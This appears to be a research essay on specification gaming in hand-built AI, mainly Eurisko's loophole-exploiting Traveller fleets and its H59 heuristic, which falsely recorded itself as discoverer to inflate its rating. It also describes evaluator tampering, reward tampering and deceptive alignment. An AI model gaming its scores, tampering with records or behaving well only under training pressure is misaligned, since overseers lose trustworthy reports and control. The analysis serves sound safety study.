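# How hand-engineered AI systems game their objectives: Eurisko and other cases without a learned objective

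## What it means for a hand-built system to game its objective

A hand-engineered AI system is a program whose rules, representations and objective people wrote themselves. In a trained system, such as a neural network, a learning procedure instead adjusts many numbers until the output fits a body of data or earns enough reward. Hand-engineering dominated AI research for its first decades and is still used in route planners and timetabling software.

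Some hand-engineered systems have scored very well on the objective their designers wrote while defeating its purpose. The best known is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed from 1976 into the early 1980s and which could alter its own rules of thumb. These cases are relevant to current debates about AI safety, where much of the worry concerns goals that a system acquires in training and that nobody chose. Some writers propose to avoid this problem by returning to code that people can read. Gédéon and Segerie (2024), in *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, suggest that plainly coded AI may be feasible in the near future and may be safe. Another post, *Where are the people building AGI in the non dumb way*, calls for general-purpose AI that its operators could understand by inspecting it, much as a programmer reads a sorting algorithm.

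### Rules, search and scores

The simplest hand-engineered systems consist of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An expert system combines a large collection of such rules, usually drawn from specialists in some trade, with a program that works out which of them apply to a given case. A haulage firm's expert system might contain the rule "if the lorry weighs more than the bridge's limit, exclude the bridge".

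Other systems search by generating many candidates (moves in a game, plans, designs, whole programs) and keeping those with the best score, which is a number or test the program uses to rank its options. There are usually more possible candidates than any computer could examine, so the systems' designers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb that propose promising candidates, discard hopeless ones or help to judge the rest.

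A programmer might write a route planner for delivery vans that stores the town as junctions and links, each link with a length in metres, and scores a route by its total length, with lower scores being better. The planner compares routes from the depot to the customer and returns the one with the lowest score. The trip is 3,100 metres by road, but the map came from a walking app and includes a wide gravel path across the park that shortens the trip to 2,200 metres, so the planner sends the van through the park.

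The arithmetic was right and the search found the true minimum. The author wanted a short drive on roads open to vans, but specified only that the drive be short.

### Gaming an objective

Objective gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers more often call this specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better specification, they note, would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top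 of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to leave out. The arm learned its movements and the van's planner learned nothing, but people wrote both scores, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the written task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the idea mathematically. They distinguish the true reward from a proxy, the imperfect reward that the system optimises in its place. A proxy is unhackable if increasing the expected proxy return (the total proxy reward a system can expect to collect) can never decrease the expected true return. Distance on the walking map is hackable because switching from the road to the park improves the proxy by 900 metres but makes the real delivery worse.

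A system that games its objective scores very well on the objective as written, whereas an ordinary bug can make it score badly. If the programmer had mistakenly counted one link twice, for example, the planner might return a route that is not the shortest. Some cases involve both, because a search can exploit a bug to raise its score. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. They class this as misspecification because the designers had assumed that the simulated physics was sound, and that assumption was part of the task even though nobody had stated it. A workable test is therefore whether the error raises or lowers the system's score.

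If the planner had permission to edit its own map file, it could reach a perfect total by setting every length to zero. This would be evaluator tampering, which means raising a score by changing the records or code that compute it. In work on trained agents, the usual term is reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues discuss it as one of the challenges of specification gaming, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it as arguably a failure of the goal that a system has learned. The difference matters for hand-built systems because, if tampering always required a learned goal, no program without one could do it.

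### Brittleness and welcome surprises

A brittle system fails on inputs its designers did not foresee. For example, the planner may return no route at all for a town with a guided busway, because its code lacks that type of link. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a corresponding distinction for trained systems, between acting incompetently in a new situation and competently pursuing the wrong goal.

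*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows both kinds of failure. A trained agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle just as skilfully, and its score kept falling further below zero. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. Similarly, a planner that crashes leaves the van in the depot, while one that games its score puts it on the grass among the pedestrians.

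The remedies also differ, because more capability tends to fix incompetence but can worsen the effects of a wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a planner that predicts the results of its actions and then rates them. If the ratings are biased, better predictions only make the planner more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about search for high reward, where a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. For example, a crude route planner that tried only main roads would not have found the gravel path.

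Gaming is hardest to distinguish from ingenuity. Suppose the planner finds a route along a service lane behind the station, which is open to vans but which none of the drivers knew about. As with the trip through the park, the search has found an unexpected candidate with a better score, but this time everyone is pleased. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum and Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, at the other. That move astonished human experts and proved pivotal in AlphaGo's game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Steven Byrnes agrees in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), and adds that a search able to find the clever solutions will also find the loopholes. Diagnosing gaming therefore requires knowing what a program's developers or users wanted as well as what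 it produced, and for systems several decades old, the record of what they wanted can be thin.

### Two places where an objective can go wrong

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives that people casually call "the system's goal." The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind. The design objective is what they use to build the system, such as a scoring function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the finished system does.

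Misspecification, or outer misalignment, is a gap between the ideal and the design objective, as in the case of the van in the park. Inner misalignment is a gap between the objective people used to train or select a system and the objective the system came to pursue. Four terms from machine learning research describe how training can open this second gap or what may result from it.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the specification was correct, because the agent earned its reward if and only if it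 collected the coin.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A route planner is an optimizer in this sense, but a bottle cap is not, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by another optimizer, such as a training procedure, and it has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which the programmers did not directly specify. Goal misgeneralization is a wider category, since Shah and colleagues do not require the trained system to contain any explicit search.

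Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has a goal different from the training objective. The system behaves well during training because training would otherwise modify its goal, and it stops behaving well once that threat has gone.

### The claim under test

These definitions suggest that if no part of a system learned its objective, inner misalignment cannot arise in it. In the route planner, the objective that guides the search is the line of code the author typed, so there is no second objective that could diverge from it.

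This reasoning holds under both senses of "inner" and "outer" that Byrnes warns are in use. In the original sense, from Hubinger and colleagues, an outer process finds a whole algorithm, as evolution produced the human brain. In Byrnes's own sense, people write the code that issues rewards, and the inner gap lies between that code and a value function, a component trained to estimate how much reward a plan will bring. In both senses, one side of the gap is learned. The claim is therefore close to true by definition, and the open questions are which real systems satisfy its condition and how much safety the condition provides. It does not protect against misspecification, so anyone who infers that a hand-built system escapes misalignment altogether must also assume that its designers wrote the right objective.

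The condition is also stricter than it looks, because systems much simpler than neural networks can have learned objectives. Shah and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking assistant with only three adjustable numbers, all of them readable, which are its weights for cost, number of stops and night travel. The assistant scores each flight by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. It searches for weights that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice. It sees two examples, and in both Alice took a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning that she dislikes expense and night travel, and dislikes stops most of all. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit the same choices, and they would belong to someone who likes paying more and flying at night. An assistant that settles on the second set can book the worst flight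 available when the options differ from those it has seen. If a programmer had typed in Alice's true weights, the assistant would not have had to infer them.

Mixed systems also fail the condition. The strongest programs for Go, chess and shogi that Hubinger and colleagues discuss combine a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics, so people wrote the search but not all of what guides it. They also consider hand-written search guided by a learned model of the objective, and conclude that such a model would remain underdetermined outside the situations it was trained on.

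### Three kinds of hand-engineered system

Even among systems that people wrote from end to end, the claim meets different conditions depending on what the system can search.

A **fixed-rule system** applies its rules without searching for a high score. Classic expert systems are one example. They may look through chains of rules for one that supports a conclusion, but they do not try out conclusions to see which scores highest. Another example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe from a list of rules. Hubinger and colleagues observe that simple rules are enough for perfect play in that game. Such a program can still contain a bad rule or fail on an unusual case, but it does not search for loopholes. The claim therefore holds easily for it, as would almost any reassuring claim about objectives. Finding no gaming among expert systems would thus be weak evidence about systems that do search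 for high scores.

A **fixed-objective search system** looks for the moves, plans or designs with the best score and cannot change its own rules. The route planner and a chess program with a hand-written formula for judging positions are both examples. These systems fully meet the definition of an optimizer, and people wrote their objectives. They are the cleanest test of how much harm misspecification can do by itself, because a learned goal cannot be the cause of any gaming they show.

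A **rule-changing system**, such as Eurisko, also searches over its own rules or programs and keeps the ones that do well. The claim is least secure for this kind of system. Hubinger and colleagues define a base optimizer as one that searches through algorithms according to some objective, and their definition does not mention neural networks. They think it more plausible that a search for the shortest program able to solve a task would find a program that is itself an optimizer. A system that rewrites its rules runs the same general type of search on a small scale. People wrote the starting rules and the scoring method, but a rule that survives the search may favour something that none of them wrote down. It is debatable whether that amounts to learning an objective. Shah and colleagues say their flight-booking assistant learns merely by searching through possibilities until one scores well,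 and by that broad definition Eurisko learned too. Eurisko, the most famous hand-built case of objective gaming, might then fall outside the claim, though the route planner would still fall within it.

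## How Eurisko built winning fleets from loopholes in a rulebook

Whether Eurisko falls outside the claim depends on which parts Lenat wrote and which its own search produced. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's design and its results in eight fields, including set theory, microchip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships.

Eurisko grew out of the Automated Mathematician (AM), a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat for the profile *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics. It modified and combined the concepts to arrive at numbers, addition, multiplication and primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written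 for sets worked badly on numbers, so he set out to build a program that could find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

### Units, slots and agendas

Eurisko stores its knowledge in units, which are records with named slots. For example, the unit for set union has an IsA slot, which lists the classes it belongs to, and a Worth slot, which holds the number 650. Many slots contain the names of other units, so the units form a network. Each kind of slot also has its own unit, which defines what that kind of slot can contain.

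Heuristics are units too, so a heuristic that recommends generalising any operation with a good record can apply to another heuristic as well as to set union. This allows Eurisko to change its own rules.

Lenat's first attempts at this failed. Each heuristic originally had one If slot and one Then slot, each holding a large block of Lisp code, and almost any change to a block ruined it. He and his colleagues gradually spread the code over dozens of narrower slots, such as one for a quick test of relevance and one for what the heuristic prints at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Lenat reports that a high percentage of changes then produced usable heuristics.

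An agenda is a list of tasks, each with a rating and the reasons behind it. Every broad topic, such as Games or Number Theory, has its own agenda, and Eurisko works through three nested loops:

1. The outer loop selects a topic and stays with it for anything from minutes to, rarely, days of computing time.
2. The middle loop takes the top task on that topic's agenda and reassesses its reasons. If the rating drops below that of the next task, the program puts the task back in the list and looks again.
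3. The inner loop finds the heuristics that bear on the task and runs them.

Each loop ends with a review, which Lenat calls a post-mortem. The review of a task covers how many rules succeeded and how much time and memory they used. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda along with new tasks that might enable it to succeed. Lenat also stored these loops as units so that the program could modify its own control code, but he admits that such modifications always caused bugs.

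### Worth and MyWorth

Eurisko keeps two ratings on many of its units, each from 0 to 1000. Worth measures how useful the thing a unit describes is in its own field. MyWorth measures how useful the unit itself has been to the program, for instance by yielding interesting analogies or using little computing time.

Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the spaceship game. The unit's two ratings, Worth and MyWorth, both started at 500. Worth fell to 100 because many tens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Almost all ships then carried that armour, and ships with energy guns kept losing. MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

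Eurisko got the figure of 100 from the results of its battles, using the game rules and the method for adjusting ratings that Lenat had supplied. The method could also credit or blame the wrong feature. Eurisko used the energy gun's decline to derive the heuristic that a weapon unable to hit at one of the game's two ranges is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat considers this good advice, but the energy gun's main problem was armour, not range.

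### From the rulebook to a fleet

Traveller is a science-fiction game published by Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player designed a fleet with an imaginary trillion credits, and the fleets then fought one another. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages of costs, limits and trade-offs. Lenat counted about 50 parameters for each ship, with roughly 10 possible values each. That gives about 10^50 designs for a single ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

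The publisher's designers had modelled the game mathematically and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start with.

He also typed in 146 units that described the game, from types of weapon to types of damage. One of them, for playing a fleet battle, had no examples, so a general heuristic added a task to the Games agenda to find some. The only way to produce an example was to design two fleets and simulate a battle between them, so Eurisko began to play the game by working through its agenda as usual.

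After each battle, Eurisko listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one fit, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth somewhat, then tried a very different design.

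Eurisko first changed the fleets at random. The results soon showed that more ships and more armour were better, and that smaller ships beat larger ones. The program turned these patterns into heuristics that steered later changes. One of the most general was to choose a nearly extreme value, but not the most extreme, in almost every design decision. The 1981 fleet therefore had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and most of them had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

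Lenat puts the total computing time by 1982 at 1,300 hours, on one or more Xerox 1100 machines that ran overnight. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles of 2 to 30 minutes each before the first tournament. The two figures are compatible, since they imply an average of about eight minutes a battle. The energy gun's unit has a creation date of 4 June 1981, and the tournament was on the 4 July weekend, so most of the first year's work must have been done in about a month.

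### How the 1981 fleet won

The tournament in San Mateo, California, had six knockout rounds. Most entrants brought about 20 large, agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one huge gun. Lenat's fleet consisted mainly of 75 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missile weapons. He describes a typical battle as follows.

| Point in the battle | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
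| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After one exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After two | 11 | 70 |
| After four | 1 | 46 |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last opposing ship. In the first exchange, the large ships destroyed 15 ships, or 0.75 each, while Eurisko's destroyed 5, or about 0.05 each. Eurisko's fleet won because it had 96 ships against 20. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete attributes the result to Lanchester's law, a simple mathematical model of attrition. In the law's square form, a fleet's strength is its kill rate per ship multiplied by the square of its number of ships. That gives the large ships 0.75 × 20², or 300, and Eurisko's fleet (5/96) × 96², or 480.

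The full sequence almost certainly happened no more than once, although Lenat calls it the most common one. By his own account, the second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, the next ones resigned in their first or second round of combat, and the last surrendered before fighting. Johnson gives the same losses, 50 ships against 19, for the first match alone.

### Two loopholes worked through

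Lenat's clearest example of a loophole is the crew rule. When an enemy shot hit a ship's crew, the crew fell to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first crew hit left 100, still enough to run the ship, whereas a crew of 99 would have fallen to 10. The two extra people protected the ship from only one crew hit, because a second would have cut the crew from 100 to 10.

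The other loophole depended on a boat that nobody could hit. In one simulation, a bad fleet lost everything except a small, unarmoured and very agile lifeboat. The opponent's larger ships missed it round after round, so they could never win. From this accident Eurisko derived a design rule that every fleet should include one such ship. Another rule then triggered a search for something that could destroy a lifeboat, which produced a ship with feeble engines, the best available targeting computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. This ship would quickly have lost to any normally armed opponent.

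Under the 1981 rules, a player could withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them. A losing fleet could leave its unhittable boat in front, pull back and repair everything else, and in effect restart the battle. If a fleet had a 30 per cent chance of getting ahead in each attempt, and repairs fully undid every failure, it would have about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting ahead at least once in ten attempts. Real repairs would not have restored sunken ships, but the player with the boat could still choose when to stop. In the final, Lenat's opponent also had slow, heavily armoured ships, but no fast boats and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat explained what he would do if he were losing, and the opponent gave up.

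Some players doubt that the tactic was as strong as this suggests. In a forum discussion with Spinward Flow, one argues that a few missile bays or large particle weapons would have defeated the boat. That fits Lenat's account that Eurisko had found a counter but the finalist's fleet didn't have one.

### The new rules of 1982

For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships, which made the unhittable boat nearly useless. They also raised the permitted technology level from 12 to 13. A player in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* points out that this made power much cheaper, which in turn made agility and large guns cheaper. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the event. Lenat told him that a week would not have been long enough in the first year.

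Many of the old designs were now illegal or pointless, but the general heuristics still applied. The nearly-extreme rule quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Lenat writes that experienced players jeered at the fleet again, and that it won a second time.

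In his paper, Lenat looks forward to the 1983 tournament, whose new rules would ban jettisonable fuel tanks. He did not take part. He told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to stop holding the tournaments if he won a third time.

### Whether this was gaming

Whether the victories count as objective gaming depends on whose purpose one considers. Eurisko did what Lenat wanted, which was to win the tournament. He calls its finds "unrealistic loopholes" with little application to real naval design, but says this was no fault because winning was the goal.

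The organisers had written the rules to represent combat between plausible fleets, and they expected entrants to bring such fleets. Lenat reports that they were chagrined by the result, and they changed the rules afterwards. The gap was therefore between the tournament's rules and the organisers' purpose, and Eurisko exploited it on Lenat's behalf. If he had asked Eurisko to design a navy, the same fleet would have been a plain case of misspecification.

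Not every feature of the fleet was a loophole. Pete considers the mass of small armoured ships consistent with both the letter and the spirit of the rules, and objects only to the lifeboat. The fuel tanks are harder to classify. The rules required the squadron to be able to make an interstellar jump of a certain length, and Lenat's ships met this requirement with external tanks. A player in *HG Starships*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion (Munn, Clark and colleagues), notes that none of the ships could jump once they had lost those tanks. An enemy could shoot the tanks off, retreat and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of fuel. This did not matter within a single tournament battle. Another player in Pete's thread replies that the ships satisfied the requirement as written, and thinks Lenat's paper suggests that the tanks were Lenat's own idea.

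Lenat attributes the program's success partly to its lack of common sense. Other entrants modelled their fleets on real warfare, which kept them to designs that the rule writers had anticipated. Eurisko had few such preconceptions. The organisers had relied on players' habits to rule out designs that they had never thought to forbid.

### What the published fleet confirms

The main evidence outside Lenat's own writing is a list of the 1981 ships. According to Mark Clark, a participant in the 1995 discussion, it appeared in the tenth issue of the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine for Traveller players. The magazine called the fleet the "most unique" and did not mention a computer, so the list confirms what Lenat entered but not how he arrived at it.

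The fleet contains 96 ships, as Lenat says, and 75 of them are of a single type, the Eurisko class. The whole fleet costs about 999 billion credits, just within the budget, under the pricing used by a player who rebuilt the main ship in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* Each ship costs 80 per cent of its full price, and each class adds a further 21 per cent once. The listed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, which would exceed the budget.

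The list also supports Lenat's remark that some weapons were there only to absorb damage. He writes that most of the ships carried a single laser for this reason. Hans Rancke-Madsen concluded much the same from the list alone in the 1995 discussion. He reasoned that weak spare weapons served as armour because the rules let the defender choose which weapon in a given category a hit removed.

The crew example does not match as well. The main ship in the list has a crew of 131, and a first hit would leave 100, which is 31 short if the ship needed all 131. The example would work if the 131 included the ship's 35 marines, because the working crew would then be 96 and 100 would be enough. But the player's rebuild gives a crew of 133 with the 35 marines counted separately. A version with fewer missile batteries needs 108, still more than 100.

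The other classes have crews of 170, 263, 19 and 2, except for the Cisor, a class of four ships whose crew size is left blank in the list. The crew-size digit in the Cisor's code is 3, which elsewhere in the list goes with crews of 100 to 999, so its crew could have been 101. Lenat may equally have taken the example from a design used only in simulation or from the 1982 fleet, or he may have simplified it for his readers. The arithmetic of the loophole is sound, but the published list does not show that the ships that decided the 1981 tournament used it.

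Lenat also mentions one small unhittable ship, whereas the list has seven, called Wasps. He describes the original lifeboat as unarmoured, but the Wasps have the same armour code as the main ships.

Lenat's claim to have become the top-ranked player in the United States also needs qualification. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, lists three national competitions in 1981, at San Mateo, at Cherry Hill in New Jersey and near Kenosha in Wisconsin. Each had a different winner, and there was no play-off. *Note to Self* argues that Lenat's fleet would have won a play-off, because the other two champions had conventional fleets.

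### How much of the work was Eurisko's

Every morning Lenat read the night's results. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he understood and liked, so a heuristic had to do well in simulated battles and also have his approval. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone. He also wrote that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised some of their value and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

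The split is an impression rather than a measurement. Lenat does not list the heuristics he removed, so readers of his paper cannot tell where the search would have gone without him. One participant in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40 per cent gives Eurisko too much credit, since Lenat was promoting his software.

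The first post in the same discussion proposes testing this by designing fleets with well-known methods, such as machine learning and genetic programming, which breeds and selects programs. If these did as well, the victory would reveal more about the game than about Eurisko. No participant reports running the test. One Traveller player dismisses the achievement as a fairly trivial exercise in repeated simulation. Another replies that if it had been trivial in 1981, other competitors would have done it.

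The 1981 runner-up provides some evidence for the sceptics. Lenat says this player had a similar but less extreme fleet, and he does not suggest that it came from a program like Eurisko. Other methods could evidently produce the central idea of many small armoured ships. The lifeboat and its counter are more likely to be ideas that only Eurisko's search found. Whether Eurisko was needed to find the loopholes matters more for Lenat's reputation than for the wider question about hand-built systems. If a plain search with fixed rules could have found the same loopholes, Eurisko's ability to rewrite its heuristics did not cause the gaming.

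Similar doubts had already arisen over AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of AI research built on large, impressive-looking systems whose theoretical content is unclear. They found its techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance. Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed AM's power to its large body of heuristics, and its limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

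Lenat had conceded more than this in his own paper the year before. He explained that AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp, and that because many mathematical ideas happen to have short definitions in Lisp, an altered definition often described another real idea. He wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) examined how AM reached numbers. Working at MIT, he partially rebuilt AM and Eurisko, starting with a version based almost directly on Lenat's descriptions. In AM, a heuristic had replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of five things became identical, and Lenat then named the results "Numbers". Haase argues that the link between these lists and the idea of number came from Lenat, and that the heuristic could do nothing further with its own output, which is why AM used it only once.

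The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed it up to find out why it succeeded and failed. But Haase credits Lenat with trying to explain AM's problems through Eurisko, and regards this as unusual in a field that tended to abandon its projects after a few examples.

None of these critics disputes the tournament wins. Their criticisms cast little doubt on Lenat's reports of what his programs produced, but they are a reason to be cautious about his explanation of why they produced it. The loopholes are easier to trust than most of his results because anyone with the rulebook can check whether they work. Programmers recovered the source code from public archives after his death, and it may eventually settle more of these questions.

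### The story of the ships that sank themselves

A different account of the 1982 victory has become popular. Gladwell (2009), quoting Lenat, writes in *How David Beats Goliath* that the new rules made a fleet's agility one of the criteria for success. Eurisko responded by having any damaged ship sink itself, which brought the average or minimum agility of the remaining fleet back up. If a fleet was rated by its least agile ship, ten ships with an agility of 6 and one damaged ship with an agility of 2 would count as a fleet of agility 2, and sinking the damaged ship would bring the rating back to 6.

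Lenat's 1983 paper does not contain the story that Eurisko scuttled its own ships. He submitted the paper in August 1982, within weeks of the tournament, and revised it in October. It describes the 1982 fleet and gives the ban on repairs as an example of the new rules. Scuttling would have illustrated a loophole more strikingly than the crew example, so Lenat had good reason to include it. Johnson interviewed Lenat about two years after the tournament, and his profile does not include the story either.

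In Gladwell's 2009 article, Lenat also says the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense and no mobility". A Hacker News commenter, jonoff, noticed that this conflicts with Johnson's version, in which the ships have heavy armour. The published list agrees with Johnson. Lenat may have mixed up the two fleets after 27 years, since the 1982 ships were unarmoured, although they were also very fast.

Players have looked for a rule that would explain the story. One player in Pete's thread points out that the published rules contain nothing about scuttling ships, so any penalty that made it worthwhile must have come from special tournament rules or from a referee on the day. Pete guesses that the organisers introduced some measure of agility for the fleet as a whole, which would fit both the fast ships in Lenat's paper and the self-sinking Lenat later recalled. Pete could not find a list of the 1982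 fleet, and neither could *Note to Self*. Until that list or the tournament's rules turn up, the story rests on what Lenat remembered more than 25 years later.

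## The Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko's fleets exploited a rulebook that other people had written and the tournament's organisers enforced. The program also gamed the ratings it used to judge its own heuristics, in this case by changing the records behind those ratings. The account of this comes from a single paragraph in Lenat's 1983 paper.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesised, called H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues read the rule with some excitement, but at first they could not understand why it was so good. They monitored it closely while the program ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 recorded its own name as one of the discoverers.

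Such records were useful in Eurisko. A unit could record which person or heuristic had created it, and other heuristics could then look for patterns, for example in everything that one person had typed in. This required the rules to have read access to the records, but they could also write to them.

### How Eurisko recorded credit

Lenat's *Starting EURISKO* (1981), a log that the program printed on 20 March 1981, shows some of the bookkeeping. Each entry headed "Working on the promising task" has a rating, a list of reasons and a "CreditTo" tag. When heuristic H7 proposed finding some examples of perfect squares, the task's tag named H7. When H1 proposed making narrower versions of a unit, other heuristics chose which slot to alter, and the tags on those tasks read "H3 H1" or "H5 H1".

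The log also prints pieces of H1's code, because the program was altering H1 at the time. The piece that adds a task to the agenda also writes the tag containing the name H1, so H1 recorded its own credit. The printed code contains no separate check that the name is right.

Eurisko's ordinary mutations could change the names inside a rule. The rule H1 rated its new conjectures with a formula that used H1's own Worth. In a variant called H1-3, a mutation had replaced H1's name in that formula with the name of another variant, H1-2. H1-3's conjectures would have been rated higher or lower depending on H1-2's Worth. The log contains nothing like H59, but it does contain small edits that connected one rule's code to another rule's record. H59 needed the same general sort of edit, one that wrote its name on conjectures that other rules had made.

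Eurisko could also change Worth. It made two variants of the unit for abbreviations by altering only the Worth slot, from 300 to 26 in one variant and to 283 in the other. It then proposed to look for examples of each and rated these tasks 363 and 492. Each rating matches the rounded average of the variant's new Worth and 700, the Worth that the log prints for one of the heuristics. Editing the stored number was therefore enough to move a unit up or down the queue. All the Worth changes in the log are reductions, so this operation would not have produced a 999, but it supports Lenat's statement that the rules had full access to the program.

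A high Worth also raised the ratings of the tasks a rule proposed. H1's code set a new task's rating to the average of H1's own Worth and that of the unit concerned. Under this formula, a rule rated 999 that proposed work on a unit rated 300 would get a task rating of about 650, whereas a rule rated 700 would get 500. If Eurisko still worked this way when H59 appeared, false credit increased a rule's share of the computer's time as well as its Worth.

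Credit also affected which units Eurisko deleted. The log contains fragments of a heuristic called H2, described as "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage". After a task that created new units, H2 appears to check the units credited with creating them and delete any that have a Worth of 175 or less and whose recorded products have led to nothing. H59 put its name only on conjectures that already had a high Worth, so a rule of this kind would probably not have deleted it.

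### A toy credit scheme

Lenat gives no formula for how credit raised a heuristic's Worth, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose ten rules each make ten conjectures, and three of each rule's ten prove valuable, for a total of 30 valuable conjectures out of 100. An eleventh rule makes no conjectures but adds its name to each valuable one after the program has rated it.

| How the scheme rewards a rule | Each of the ten working rules | The rule that signs everything valuable |
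|---|---|---|
| One credit for each valuable conjecture that carries its name | 3 | 30 |
| One credit for each valuable conjecture, divided equally among the names on it | 1.5 | 15 |
| The share of conjectures carrying its name that are valuable | 30% | 100% |

Dividing the credit halves each rule's total and still leaves the eleventh rule with ten times as much as any other. Rewarding the success rate instead of the number of successes does not help, because the rule adds its name only to discoveries that have already been rated highly. A program that computed any of these scores perfectly would still rank the idle rule first.

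A better measure would compare the results with and without each rule. Removing one of the working rules would reduce the total from 30 valuable conjectures to 27, while removing the eleventh would leave it at 30. But an exact comparison needs a separate run for every rule, which would take a lot of computing time. Lenat reports that Eurisko ran for about 500 hours in its work on elementary mathematics.

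### The layer of protected code

Lenat found this kind of cheating especially hard to prevent because any safeguard he added would itself have been code, and the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

The protected layer was a retreat from a design that let Eurisko change its own heuristics and control loops. Eurisko could no longer change the part of the program that judged the rest.

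The paper does not specify what the layer contained. If it held only the code that turned lists of discoverers into ratings, H59 could have carried on as before, because it had supplied false data to that code and never needed to change it. To stop H59, the layer would also have had to control which rules could write to the lists, for example by recording which rule was running when a conjecture appeared and ignoring what the rules reported.

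Fully protecting the ratings from tampering would not have prevented the fleet designs, because protected code cannot ensure that a score measures the right thing. The lifeboat and the two extra crew members scored well in simulated battles that Eurisko ran and recorded correctly.

### Payment and property among rules

Other programs built from competing rules have had trouble with freeloaders. John Holland, the computer scientist who pioneered genetic algorithms, designed classifier systems, in which many simple rules post messages to a shared list and respond to each other's. Each rule has a strength and bids part of it for the chance to act. If the rule wins, the amount it bid goes to the rules whose messages it used. When the system receives a reward from its environment, the reward goes to the rules active at that moment.

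Credit passes back along a chain of rules, so a rule that helps set up a later success eventually gets some. But a rule can also get credit just by being active when a reward arrives. If five rules are active and only four helped earn the reward, the fifth is credited like the others. Like H59, it gets credit it didn't earn, but without having to write its name anywhere.

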